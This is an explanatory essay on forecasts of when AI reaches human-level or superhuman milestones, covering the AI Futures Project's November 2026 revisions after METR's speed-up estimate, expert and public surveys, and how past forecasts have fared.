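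The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The project defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes an automated coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two harder milestones. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

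| Forecaster and date | Threshold | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general": four tests, all on a computer | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General": four tests, including robotics | None | October 2032 |
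| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | None | 47% say it exists or will within two years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, April 2026 | Automated coder | None stated | Median of mid-2028 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Apparently the same | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

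Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder is later than his date for the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, only because he gave the coder date in April, seven months before the other two.

### The revisions of November 2026

AI Futures has moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it released a new model with representative dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese editor 一色 attributes the delay partly to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo himself expected an automated coder sooner, in late 2029, and in April 2026 he moved that date to mid-2028.

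One of his reasons in April was that he had lowered his requirement for the milestone. He had thought that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings. He estimated that horizons were doubling every four months, so at a constant rate the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

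AI Futures made its larger revision on 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. AI Futures calculated that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which its forecasters had not expected. In August, Kokotajlo, who generally expects the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but even in his version of the model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%. All the forecasters now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

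They extended recent trends and got dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also kept only the runs of their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and got a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May, the median moved later.

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. Selecting runs that match the estimate also means relying on a small minority to which a model had assigned a low probability, and the mismatch might mean that the model was wrong. The authors looked for such an error but reached no strong conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

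The result is also sensitive to METR's figure. The 1.7 follows from METR's central estimate that the pace had doubled. METR said that an increase as low as 1.3 times wouldn't surprise it, and with that figure the same calculation would give about 1.2, the speed-up that AI Futures assumed for May in its slower calculation.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, expects very rapid progress very soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. This is a forecast of harm, and its date could differ from that of any AGI milestone, because a system could cause harm before it is human-level in everything and might cause none once it is.

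Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz's own view is less extreme than AI Futures'. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also thinks many people were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a fast internal pace for months.

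Others saw less reason to change their forecasts. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much", a fair complaint given how much Anthropic removed. The magazine found that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still expect them to be a few years away, not a few months. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

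### Disagreement about speed

Forecast dates vary partly because surveys define human level differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts about machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by around 2040 to 2050. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked about every task and got a later date, 2061, as expected for a harder threshold.

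But definitions can't explain the largest gap among the current forecasts. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI cover nearly the same work, but the AI Futures threshold is higher because an AI must beat the top experts instead of the 90th percentile. If the two groups agreed about the speed of progress, AI Futures would give the later date. Instead, it gives up to a 65% chance of arrival before 2028, while the institute's experts have a median of 2050. The institute's panel answered six months earlier, before METR's report, and AI Futures assumes no deliberate slowdown. These differences might account for several years of the gap, but probably not two decades.

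People also disagree widely when they answer the same question. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a date for high-level machine intelligence 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. This suggests that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about its consequences. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models than the public does, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company.

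Individual forecasters are uncertain as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions to disagreement between the institute's experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 2050 can therefore come from forecasters who each consider both 2035 and 2080 quite possible.

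The choice of definition matters less if progress is fast. AI Futures expects a superhuman AI researcher to build better systems so quickly that a top-expert-dominating AI could follow within months, so choosing one milestone over the other would barely change its forecasts. If progress is slow, the same gap in ability could take decades to close. Most surveyed researchers did not expect a singularity to arrive at the same time as human-level AI. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that this would happen within 30 years of that milestone.

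### How earlier forecasts have fared

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. The translation date looks about right, and the essay date looks too late. They also expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, though it is too early to judge that forecast, and didn't expect it to write a bestselling book until 2049. In every later survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier. If forecasters used all the available evidence, they should revise their dates in both directions, so repeated revisions toward earlier dates suggest that they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

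The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have made the same kind of mistake. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6% chance in any one year. Alpöge and Claude announced their proof about a year later. One early success doesn't refute a forecast of 60%, but the institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

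Some forecasters have expected progress too soon. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports an earlier survey in which the American public gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, decades before the experts' dates. With 2026 almost over, the best agents still fail more than 80% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had found them reasonably compelling, and they might have implied a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's was a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, so the fast scenario's date was not far off.

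People who follow AI closely have sometimes made better forecasts about specific tests. In AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, most forecasters expected that during 2025 AI would close most of the gap with the best human performance on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. By May, AI had passed the median human expert on those tasks.

The record of *AI 2027* is harder to judge because its authors have changed their view of it. In December 2025 they thought its dates were several years too early. In November 2026 they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for April 2027. But that calculation uses METR's estimate of 2, and the five-month lead would shrink or disappear if the true figure were closer to 1.3. The scenario's main predictions, about what happens after AI takes over AI research, are not due until 2027.

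Success at predicting benchmark scores is good evidence that a forecaster can judge the pace of progress on well-specified tests. It is weaker evidence that they can judge progress in managing a project or choosing what to study, which few benchmarks measure. It is even weaker evidence that they can predict an intelligence explosion, because a person can predict scores well by extending a trend that an explosion would break.

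Forecasters who have underestimated progress on benchmarks should still bring their AGI dates forward. Suppose the institute's experts are right about how far AI has to go, but progress is twice as fast as they expect. The 24 years between 2026 and their median date would shrink to 12, moving the median to 2038. For AI to reach their threshold by the end of 2027, progress would have to average well over ten times the speed they expect, or AI would have to be much closer to the threshold than they think.
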